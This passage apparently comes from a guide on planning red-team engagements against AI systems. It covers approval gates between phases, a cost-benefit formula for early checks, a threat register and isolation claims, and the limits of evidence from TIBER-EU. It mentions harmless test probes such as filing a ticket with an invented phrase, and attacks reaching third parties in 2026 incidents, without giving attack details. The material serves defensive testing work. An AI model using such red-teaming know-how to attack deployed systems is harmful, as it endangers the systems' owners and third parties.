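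Permission to return to an earlier phase helps only if returning is quick. A team can approve one path at a time, so work on the refund threats can start while someone else finishes the diagram of the log store. If the team has permission to use the system, it can also run harmless experiments, such as filing a ticket with an invented phrase, before the diagram is approved.

Whether an early check is worth its time depends on what it is likely to catch. Suppose a check takes *c* hours, has a probability *q* of finding an error that would otherwise surface during testing, and saves *s* hours of work when it does. It saves time on average if

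*q* × *s* > *c*

If two people each spend an hour on the flow table, *c* is 2 person-hours. If a missing flow would waste a day for each of two testers, *s* is 16, and the check saves time on average if it finds such an error more than one time in eight. That seems likely for a system with a ticket store, two tools and poor documentation, but it may not be for a simple chatbot without tools.

This calculation leaves out harm to other people, so it shouldn't decide the last handoff. An error in the register mostly wastes the team's time or leaves a threat untested, but a wrong claim about isolation can let an attack reach a third party's system, as happened in the 2026 incidents. For an engagement as short as the retailer's, the first two handoffs can be one-hour meetings while other work continues, and only the third requires all work to stop.

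There is little evidence about how much gates improve results. The European Commission cites experience with TIBER-EU to justify several of its rules, including the 12-week minimum, but no comparison between tests with and without approvals. Banks that undergo these tests also have larger budgets and more experienced security staff than most owners of AI systems, so a gate that works well for them may only delay a small team.
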